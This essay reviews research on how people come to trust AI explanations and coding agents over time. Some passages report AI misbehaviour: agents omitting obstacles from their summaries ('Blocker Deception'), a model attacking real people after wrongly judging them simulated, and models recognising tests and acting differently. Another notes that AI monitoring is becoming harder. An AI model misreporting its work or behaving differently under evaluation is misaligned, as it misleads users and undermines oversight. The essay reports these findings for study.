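If explanations help users explore, their main benefit may come later, when users recognize a kind of failure they have seen before. A study with one session is unlikely to detect this benefit, and *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI advice have only one.

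In *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Bernardo and Seva had 103 people use an image classifier with explanations for three days. They measured participants' trust, reliance and emotional reactions, and how useful participants found the explanations. At first, people who found the explanations more useful also trusted and relied on the AI more, but this link weakened over time, as did the link between trust and reliance. The effect of emotional reactions stayed about the same. They conclude that designers of systems for longer use should prioritize the emotional side of explanations.

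A more favorable reading of the fading effect is that the explanations have already taught users what they needed to know. Once Kira has learned about the striped objects, she learns nothing new from another explanation of a badger's face, so explanations should matter less to her on the third day than on the first. Bernardo and Seva's analysis shows how strongly people's responses were related, but not whether people had become better at recognizing the classifier's mistakes. Their advice is also risky if a designer's goal is appropriate reliance, because how pleasant an explanation is doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

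*Open Questions* describes a few other studies that followed people for longer or through repeated tasks. In repeated legal decisions, trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and when errors occurred. Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players who could get feedback from an AI, and found that whether players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it. In a field study by Kahr and colleagues, logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognized its imperfections. These studies support the idea that explanations and errors affect more than the case in which they occur. But *Open Questions* notes that researchers have studied whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not whether they keep their ability to reason without it. People who lose that ability will also find it harder to notice the AI's errors.

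### Are ten cases enough?

Hoffman and colleagues are more optimistic about how quickly people learn. In the closing pages of *Measures for explainable AI*, they remark that people need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model and begin to trust an AI system. They call this an "interesting suggestion" from research that used their measures. The nearest work they cite is a 2020 study by Schraagen and colleagues, but they give no figures and don't say what counts as a reasonable mental model.

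The suggestion is plausible for what a system usually does. After ten photographs, Kira could probably tell that her program names deer reliably and often marks a badger's face. But she is unlikely to have seen a rare failure. If a failure occurs in a share *f* of cases, independently of what came before, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* cases is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in 10 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
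|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 89% | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 2,995 |

Ten correct answers in a row are also weak evidence that a system is reliable. A program that fails in a quarter of cases will get ten in a row right about 6% of the time. Seeing one failure is often not enough to learn its cause. Kira would need to see several mistakes involving badgers to discover from experience alone that stripes were the cause, and she would have to know that each answer was wrong. After ten cases with a nearly perfect system, people may form a confident mental model that leaves out everything they need to watch for. Hoffman and colleagues themselves ask whether the rare errors of a system that is right 95% of the time might be the more serious ones.

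Ten well-chosen cases could be enough. A new ranger might learn about the program's problem with stripes from five photographs of badgers and five of towels and deck chairs. This is probably the best practical argument for treating explanation as exploration, because during training users can see failures they would otherwise not encounter for months. But someone must already know where the system fails, and nobody may know that about a general-purpose language model, which people use for tasks its developers never tested.

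### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people and AI do better together than either would alone only if the explanations let people verify the AI's advice, which would explain many of these results. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its decision. People can verify a path drawn through a maze by checking whether it hits a wall, which is quicker than solving the maze. But a list of reasons why a student will probably pass doesn't let them verify the prediction before the grades come out.

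On this view, an explanation should give users evidence about the answer. In a fact-checking study by Greta Warren, Sun and colleagues, included in Sun's thesis, participants judged claims with an AI's help. In every condition, they consistently relied on evidence to check the AI's conclusions. But evidence helps only if users read it, and a citation they don't open just gives them another reason to accept the answer. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a review of earlier experiments found that access to sources may help people identify a language model's wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the sources give the answer little support.

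People can also check an explanation against what they already know. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), people saw which words had led a program to classify reviews as fake. When they couldn't see why a word mattered, they ignored it or made up a reason unrelated to how the program worked, much as Hoffman's "Cognitive Vacuum Law" predicts. They then saw general language patterns, generated by a language model, that might make those words informative. Eight participants began to think about these patterns instead of single words. They could compare the program's reasoning with their own, and became more selective about when to follow it. The study was small and relied on participants' accounts, so it is better evidence of how an explanation can help than of how often it does.

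Some people prefer not to see an AI's explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. Many chose not to look, especially when their bonuses depended on the loans being repaid. A clearer explanation would not have helped them, because they had a reason to avoid it.

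These studies suggest that explanations help people tell good outputs from bad when they point to something people can check with less effort than doing the task themselves, and when people have the knowledge and motive to check it. When explanations only make an answer sound reasonable, people tend to accept more answers, both good and bad. Warnings about a system's weak spots might also help because users can remember them, even if the warnings can't show whether a particular output is right. Researchers could test this by giving one group explanations for a week and another group none, then removing the explanations and comparing how often each group accepts right and wrong advice. If the first group still rejects more wrong advice but no more right advice, the explanations have taught people something about when to rely on the system.

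## How does people's reliance on AI agents change with experience?

An AI agent acts by itself, whereas Hugo's claims program only makes recommendations for him to act on. If a user asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a website, it may read dozens of files, edit several of them, run tests and publish the result. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students who were new to agents, points out that users have to judge whether an agent should have taken an action at all, as well as whether its output is correct. Most of the evidence on how people's reliance on agents changes comes from programmers, who were the first to use them on a large scale.

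### What reliance on an agent consists of

Suppose Lena runs an online shop and uses a coding agent to maintain its website. She first decides whether to delegate a job. She can then approve the agent's actions one by one or in advance. She can watch and interrupt the agent while it works, and check the result afterward. She may rely on the agent heavily in one of these decisions and hardly at all in another.

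Practitioners combine these forms of reliance in different ways. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about supervising agents, 69% said they interrupted or redirected an agent when necessary, 52% checked the result at the end, 51% set limits before it started, and 40% let it run with little active monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise describes oversight as improvised practices that keep evolving, from configuring the agent to verifying its work.

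People outside software development seem to prefer supervising an agent before and after it does a task. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined posts by people who use OpenClaw, an agent for everyday tasks such as writing to possible business contacts. When they described its work as useful, they had given it instructions beforehand or reviewed the outcome afterwards. They complained when it stopped to ask about steps they had already approved.

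People sometimes work without an agent for reasons other than distrust. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 51% did so when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how these habits differ with experience. Anthropic develops the Claude language models and sells a coding agent called Claude Code. Its researchers used software that analyzes millions of interactions and reports patterns without showing them individual conversations. They could link each Claude Code user's sessions, and they divided sessions into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or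 gets interrupted.

| Measure | Earlier or less experienced | Later or more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Running time that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |

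The first two rows compare users with different amounts of experience, while the third compares dates, so it can't show that any particular person let the agent run for longer. The third row also describes very unusual turns, whereas the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. The longest runs got somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast and people had returned from holidays, perhaps with more tightly defined work.

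"Experienced" also has an unusual meaning in the first two rows, where it describes people who used Claude Code very heavily but for less than half a year. These rows cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day.

### Why approvals and interruptions can rise together

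Automatic approval and interruption both increase with experience, which seems odd if the first shows trust and the second shows distrust. Anthropic explains that users change how they supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

A user's interruption rate alone doesn't show whether her supervision has become better or worse. Suppose Lena gives her agent 100 jobs in her first month, and it starts to do something wrong in ten of them. She reviews each action before it runs, so she refuses the wrong step in eight jobs, interrupts the agent in one and misses the problem in one. By her sixth month, she approves everything in advance. The agent again goes wrong in ten jobs out of 100, and she notices and interrupts six of them. Her interruption rate has risen from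 1% to 6%, but she stops six mistakes instead of nine. The rate would also have risen if she had watched more carefully and interrupted all ten.

A single trust score could stay the same while Lena's way of working changed completely, because it would combine different expectations. She may expect the agent to write good code and feel sure that she can undo most of its mistakes, which makes her willing to approve its actions in advance. She may also expect it to misunderstand vague instructions, which gives her a reason to keep watching. Her willingness to approve may also depend on things other than the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents were more likely to grant an agent permission when it worked in a controlled or isolated environment.

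Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers' overall levels explained 28% of the variation in the answers, and average differences between activities explained only 2%. The other 70% includes measurement error and each developer's own pattern, such as giving an agent more autonomy with tests than with security. These results suggest that a single score per developer would capture real differences between developers but miss most of the variation.

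Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review their agents' actions carefully, either. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Judging these developers by their code reviews would overstate how cautious many of them are, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code.

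### Does this show that trust grows?

Anthropic writes that the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". This is plausible and would fit the laboratory experiments in which trust rose slowly while a machine worked well. But the records cover only people's actions and not their expectations, and the rise could have had several other causes.

One possibility is that the people who stay differ from those who leave. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything in advance and the other 80 never do. By the 750th session, 12 of the first group and 18 of the second are still using the agent. The rate of automatic approval has doubled from 20% to 40% (12 of 30), although no user's behavior has changed. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges this problem in a later report on its chat service, noting that it does not observe people who signed up a year earlier and have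 since stopped using it.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, show that people who keep using an agent differ from those who give up. They had usage records for tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers, including some who never tried the agents. They counted engineers as staying with one agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI, if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days. Engineers were more likely to stay if they had been producing the most code beforehand or if their colleagues used the agent. Those who had already used Copilot in their code editors were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to stay. The study shows that this kind of selection happens, but it didn't measure approvals, so we can't use it to estimate how much of Anthropic's result selection explains.

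Anthropic could test this explanation with data it already has, by looking at the first 50 sessions of users who later reached 750. If these users approved automatically in 20% of those early sessions, their behavior changed with experience. If the figure was already close to 40%, most of the apparent change came from other users leaving.

The default settings also matter, because Claude Code asks new users to approve each action until they choose otherwise. A user who wanted automatic approval from the beginning but took a month to find the setting would look like someone whose trust had grown. Anthropic acknowledges this. It also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The agent changed too, since Anthropic released new models during these months. Everyone in the comparison had signed up recently, so people generally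 reached their 750th session later in the year than their tenth, and often with a different model.

Anthropic was also studying its own product. It concluded, among other things, that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, which suits a company that sells agents. Anthropic lists the study's weaknesses, but outsiders can't examine the records.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) partly tests Anthropic's findings using almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs, mostly of Claude Code. Users interrupted the agents in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. This rate stayed about the same from January to September 2026, but individual users may still have interrupted more as they gained experience, because new people kept joining and could have held the average down. Anthropic also reports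 that, on complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In the public logs, however, it asked in about 3% of turns, slightly less often than people interrupted. The programmers in these logs were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool's own makers, so these users may not be typical.

Interruptions are also a narrow measure of how people respond to an agent. In the public logs, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, ten times as often as they interrupted it. People who let an agent finish and then ask for changes are still supervising it.

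Not all interruptions are corrections. When Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A rise from 5% to 9% could therefore reflect sharper judgment, less patience or both. Baumann and colleagues found that users often interrupted just as the agent moved from planning to carrying out the plan. This suggests good timing, since stopping the agent before it has changed any code disrupts little.

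Within Anthropic, by contrast, employees intervened less often over time. Between August and December 2025, their average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Both results can be right, because one measures interventions per session and the other measures interruptions per turn. But if fewer interventions and more interruptions can both be taken as signs of growing trust, neither is a good test of it.

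### Approval fatigue

Users may also approve more because they are tired of being asked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. These users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that they had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. In their survey, 34% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 32% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times. Fatigue and earned trust seem to be about equally common reasons for paying less attention, and the same person may have both.

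Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests. That rate could be exactly right if 93% of the requests are sensible. Wu and colleagues found a better sign of a problem. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the risks evidently doesn't make people check each request, though this survey can't show why.

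*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tried to separate habit from learning among people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, the reviewers approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. Those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The paper considers this more consistent with habit, on the assumption that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. That assumption is doubtful, because checking takes time and reviewers with good reason to expect sound code can sensibly do less of it. They would also have less to comment on if the code had improved. The paper grants that some of the reduction may be rational.

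Fatigue explains the rise in automatic approval at least as well as trust does, since approving everything in advance stops the requests. It explains the rise in interruptions less well, because someone who has stopped paying attention has no particular reason to interrupt more, except that interrupting is now the only way to stop the agent. Anthropic's two trends together are therefore some evidence that fatigue isn't the whole explanation, but they would also appear if some users had stopped watching while others watched closely.

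### Experience with the agent and knowledge of the task

Someone can use an agent for months and still know little about the work she gives it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task, regardless of how long she had used the agent. An accountant who had never written a program could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to follow.

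People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Experts handed over more work at a time: each of their instructions set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

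These results suggest that people who can judge an agent's work can safely give it more to do. Lena might let the agent rewrite her shop's discount rules because she would spot a wrong price at once, but she might watch it closely when it changes the payment system, which she doesn't understand. Her reliance would then depend on both her knowledge of each job and her opinion of the agent.

However, the ratings may exaggerate the benefit of expertise. Claude judged users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so a session that went smoothly could make a user look more expert than they were. The study also compared sessions rather than following people as they learned, so it can't show that novices would delegate more as they gained expertise.

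More experienced users sometimes delegate less. In its report on chat users, Anthropic found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were less likely to hand Claude a whole task and more likely to work on it with Claude in several rounds. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about three to five percentage points depending on what the analysis took into account. They may have learned to collaborate better with practice, or early adopters may have been better at it from the start.

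### Asking people more than once

Only a few studies have asked the same people about their attitudes as they gained experience, and most concern assistants that suggest code rather than agents that act. *DoubleAgents* (2025), an exception, describes an agent that helps organizers with planning and scheduling. Its users answered questions before and after using it in their own work. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with delegating planning rose from about 5 to 6.5, and their reported reliance rose from 4.90 to 5.75. They said the agent's behavior had become more predictable and easier to follow. Anthropic's records lack this kind of evidence, although people who have invested time in a new tool may want to speak well of it.

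Studies of coding assistants show more mixed results. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) measured students' trust in GitHub Copilot after one hour and after ten days. Trust rose on average, but some students said they trusted it less because of its wrong suggestions. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61% of developers said their reliance on AI tools had increased since they first adopted them, and 15% said it had decreased. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, six months apart. Most rated their productivity the same both times, but the share who said some part of their work had become worse rose from 14% to 27%. People can therefore keep using a tool and finding it useful while growing less happy with it.

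Some worries may not fade with use. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that developers who used agents more tended to trust them somewhat more, but were just as concerned about becoming too reliant on them. The survey questioned each person only once, so it compares heavy and light users rather than tracking how individuals change.

### How to tell learning from habit

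To find out whether Lena has learned when to rely on her agent, researchers would need to know which of its actions were right. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing human reviewers with requests that contain a deliberate error, which the system blocks before it can do harm. The invented figures below show how often Lena might approve requests in such a test.

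| Type of request | First month | Sixth month, if she has learned | Sixth month, if she approves from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Contains a planted error | 30% | 10% | 80% |

If one request in 20 contained an error, she would approve 94% of all requests after learning and 97% out of habit. Because these rates are so close, her response to the errors would distinguish learning from habit better than her overall approval rate would.

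*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates the same two changes in a formula for tools that give advice. In simplified notation, the effect of earlier exposure to a tool is

effect of exposure = *p*₁ × *g*₁ − *p*₀ × *g*₀

where *p* is the share of decisions in which people yield to the tool and *g* is the average effect of the tool on those decisions. The subscript 1 stands for people who have used the tool before and 0 for people who are new to it. Suppose new users yield in 30% of decisions and become 10 percentage points more accurate in those, which adds 3 points to their overall accuracy. Experienced users could add 6 points by yielding in 60% of decisions with the same benefit each time, or by yielding in 30% with a benefit of 20 points each time. Their overall accuracy improves equally, but only the second group has become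 better at choosing when to yield.

Researchers would also have to ask Lena what she expects. Before some jobs, she could rate how likely the agent is to do each part correctly, as in the experiment with the plant-naming program. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes collecting trust ratings alongside records of what people delegate, to see where the two diverge. If Lena approved more while her expectations stayed the same, fatigue or lack of time would explain this better than trust. Researchers would also need to follow people who stop using the agent, and to compare early and late sessions on similar jobs with the same model.

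Once Lena approves everything in advance, she no longer sees requests, so researchers can't test her with planted ones. They would have to place a harmless error in the middle of a job and record whether she interrupts, and how often she interrupts when nothing is wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long a person takes to notice that an agent needs help, how long they take to regain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

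## Why is past experience a weak guide to an AI agent, and what can help?

A test with planted errors can show whether Lena has learned when to rely on the agent she has today. What she learned will help her next month only if the agent still behaves the same way, and she could learn it only by finding out how the agent's work had turned out. Learning when to rely on a machine depends on four conditions: stable behavior, visible outcomes, representative cases and truthful feedback. Laboratory experiments usually guarantee them. In Yang and colleagues' memory experiment, the computer aid was equally accurate throughout, participants saw the outcome of every trial, later trials resembled earlier ones, and the researchers gave participants the correct answers. People who use agents outside the laboratory can lose any of these conditions.

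### New models and uneven ones

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 75 days later, on November 17 (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). If a model fails in one job out of 100, someone who gives it four jobs a day needs about 75 days to have a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once. By then she may be using a different model. Even a Claude Code user who has run 750 sessions may have run few of them with the current model.

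A new version can also be better in some ways and worse in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was gone. This is one commentator's judgment, but OpenAI's own tests were also mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks but more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

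Even a model that stays the same can succeed at one task and fail at a close variant. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged only 86%. All five could answer every group if they had several tries, so they were able to answer correctly but did not do so every time.

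The test probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong. Mistakes in reading pictures also made up 73% of the wrong answers, and a coding agent that works mostly with text would make fewer of those. But the test used single questions, while an agent's job has many steps. An agent that got each step right 97% of the time and never noticed its mistakes would finish a 20-step job without an error only 54% of the time. Real agents would do better because they catch and repair many of their mistakes, but someone who has seen an agent handle many short tasks still can't simply expect the same success with a long one.

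### Errors that surface late or never

Suppose Lena's agent rewrites the way her shop calculates refunds. The shop's automatic tests pass, and everything works for two months. In January, people start returning Christmas presents bought with a discount code, and the shop refunds the full price. By then the agent has changed the website 200 times. Lena may never trace the error to the rewrite, and she has already counted that job as a success and given the agent harder ones.

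Lena also learns about much of the agent's work from the agent's own summary. Kira, the park ranger, could look at a photograph and see a towel, but Lena would have to read hundreds of lines of code to check what a summary left out. OpenAI's finding about obstacles, one of which was a missing file, therefore matters to anyone trying to learn from experience. If Lena asks for new prices from a supplier's file and the file isn't there, an agent might use last month's prices and report that it has updated the shop.

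Such omissions can make a worse agent look better. Suppose Lena's old agent fails in 10 of 100 jobs and tells her about 8 of the failures, while the new one fails in 12 and tells her about 5. If she doesn't discover the rest, she will count 92 successes for the old agent and 95 for the new one. The models of trust that count successes and failures would predict that she trusts the worse agent more.

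OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a document on the models' safety, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", but Lena's record is wrong whether an omission is deceptive or merely careless. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. This is encouraging, but an agent's honesty about its work can then depend on instructions that the user didn't write and may never see.

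A company can have a second AI system watch what an agent does and read its written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Users who depend on a monitor's reports may therefore also have to check how well the monitor works.

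### Trials that don't resemble real work

New users tend to start by giving an agent small jobs, and its success with those is weak evidence that it can handle large ones. The volunteers in the plant-naming experiment faced the same problem when the first 30 photographs showed no seedlings.

AI agents pose a further difficulty because a model may recognize that someone is testing it. Anthropic looked for this in its Claude Mythos 5.2 model with tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of the test transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that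 estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the test results.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Asking an agent what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

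These studies concern unusual and dangerous situations, and they don't show that an agent would write different code for a copy of Lena's shop than for the real one. They matter to her mainly because she has to rely on other people's tests for anything too rare or dangerous to try herself, and those tests may not show how the model behaves in use.

### Reviewing the plan first

If an agent's record is a weak guide, a user could instead judge each job before it starts. Many agents can write out a plan for the user to correct. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps people know when to trust an agent. In the study, 248 online workers each used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. One group could edit the agent's plans, a second could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, a third could do both, and a fourth could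 do neither.

The agent's original plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. After seeing or editing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with any lower rating. The ranges in the table cover the two groups that edited plans, except in the last column, where they cover all four groups.

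| Task | Quality of original plan (1 to 5) | Average quality after editing | People with calibrated trust in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 11% to 27% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11% to 21% |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 3% to 10% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 80% to 97% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 82% to 90% |
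| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 75% to 85% |

Most participants trusted most plans, good or bad. On average, their trust matched the plan's quality about 50% of the time, whether or not they could edit the plans. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also have scored 50%. Editing improved only the currency plan and made the three sound plans worse. It also left participants less confident in the plans and increased their mental effort and frustration.

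The currency plan shows how easy it was to miss a flaw. The task required two transactions and the agent could take only one action per step, but the plan put both transactions into one step. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result. In the two groups that could split the step, only 10% and 13% of people did so.

Approving actions one by one helped more in the trip task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 22% of people who could correct its actions got the right result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't, so most people who could have stopped the mistake didn't. Across all six tasks, the share of correct results ranged from 47% to 56% in the four groups, and those who took part had no consistent advantage.

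The measure of calibrated trust has a weakness, because a plan's quality predicted the outcome less well than people might have expected. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent carried it out correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so people who trusted it to work were usually right. The trip plan counted as sound, but it led to the right result only 6% of the time when nobody intervened. Of the 717 cases in which a plan had the top rating, about a third ended in a wrong result.

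Participants who reported more experience with automatic assistants tended to trust this agent more, but their trust in its results was slightly less accurate (the correlation between experience and accuracy was −0.20). The correlation is weak and people rated their own experience, but it does not support the idea that familiarity with such systems teaches people when to rely on a new one.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the paper came out. Current agents write much better plans, so users will see fewer flawed ones, although the remaining flaws may be harder to spot. The participants were carrying out somebody else's requests in a simulation, whereas Lena knows what she wants for her shop and would lose real money if the job went wrong, so she might read a plan more carefully. The experiment gives her good reason to use a plan to correct misunderstandings about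 the goal, but little reason to expect the job to succeed because she approved the plan.

### Evidence to check and limits to know

Lena can also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's summary. After a change to the discount rules, she could have the shop recalculate 50 past orders and list every price that differs from what the customer paid. She can read the list in two minutes and would notice a $40 coat priced at $4. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments suggest this kind of easy check should help, but they tested advice about a single answer. An agent's job can have side effects that nobody thought to include in the evidence. For example, a list of prices wouldn't show that the agent had also deleted the customers' addresses.

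Developers can tell users about an agent's limits in advance, as OpenAI did when it announced that its new models more often fail to mention obstacles. A user who reads this can tell the agent to list everything it couldn't find or do. Most users probably won't read it, and those who do may have forgotten it by the time a file goes missing. As part of responsivity, Chiou and Lee want a machine to communicate its limits when they matter, instead of performing well in a few demonstrations and leaving the rest to its terms of use. The confidence display in McGuirl and Sarter's flight simulator did this for pilots, but an agent can't warn anyone about a missing file it hasn't noticed.

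A warning can also go out of date when the model changes. If the next version reports every obstacle but makes more mistakes with dates, users who remember the old warning will check for unreported obstacles instead of wrong dates.

### Choosing a role

Users don't have to give a capable agent all the freedom it could handle. Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what an agent is able to do. They describe five levels, each defined by the user's role. The examples from Lena's shop do not come from their paper.

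| User's role | How they divide the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request. | Lena changes the payment page herself and asks the agent what an error message means. |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time. | Lena writes the new returns policy while the agent builds the form for it. |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences. | The agent redesigns the home page and asks her which products to feature. |
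| Approver | The agent asks only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action. | The agent updates product pages and asks before it publishes them. |
| Observer | The agent works without any input, and the user has only an off switch. | The agent resizes photographs overnight on a copy of the site. |

A user can choose her role according to how much harm an error would do and how soon she would discover it, so she needs less faith in the agent's record. But every role has its own weakness. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may start approving requests without checking them, and that small errors can build up over many steps when the user only observes. They also accept that users sometimes make the result worse, for instance when the material is too complex for them to understand. Some participants in He and colleagues' experiment did so by damaging sound plans, although their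 tasks were simple.

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover only one model with specific instructions and tools in a specific setting. If the developer changed any of these, it would have to renew the certificate, though the review could be quicker for a minor update. This suits the problem of changing models well, because it defines when an agent's past record no longer applies. Nobody has yet shown that people choose better roles or get better results with such certificates.

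### Designing for interdependence

Designers once listed what people do better and what machines do better, then gave each task to one or the other. Chiou and Lee consider this adequate for well-planned settings such as early factory lines, but inadequate for uncertain work that needs many decisions along the way. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, Hoffman's coauthors on the essay about active exploration for trusting, propose designing for interdependence instead, because a person and a machine often need each other's help even on a task that one of them mainly carries out. For each part of a job, designers ask who could do it, who could help, and what each would need from the other.

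The machine must therefore be observable, so that people can see its relevant state and what it is doing. It must be predictable enough for them to plan their own actions around it. It must also be directable, so that they can change what it does in time to make a difference. When Lena's agent updates prices, for example, she might see which supplier file it has opened, know that it always changes prices before descriptions, and be able to exclude one brand without stopping the whole job.

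This proposal may explain why plan review had disappointing results. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could see the plan and change it, but they had trouble predicting what the agent would do with it. Many didn't realize that a step with two transactions would produce only one, and they couldn't add a step once the agent had started. He and colleagues suggest showing, beside each step of the plan, the action that the agent would take, so that people can see the consequences of an edit while making it. This would make the agent more predictable, and a new experiment could test whether it also improves people's trust.

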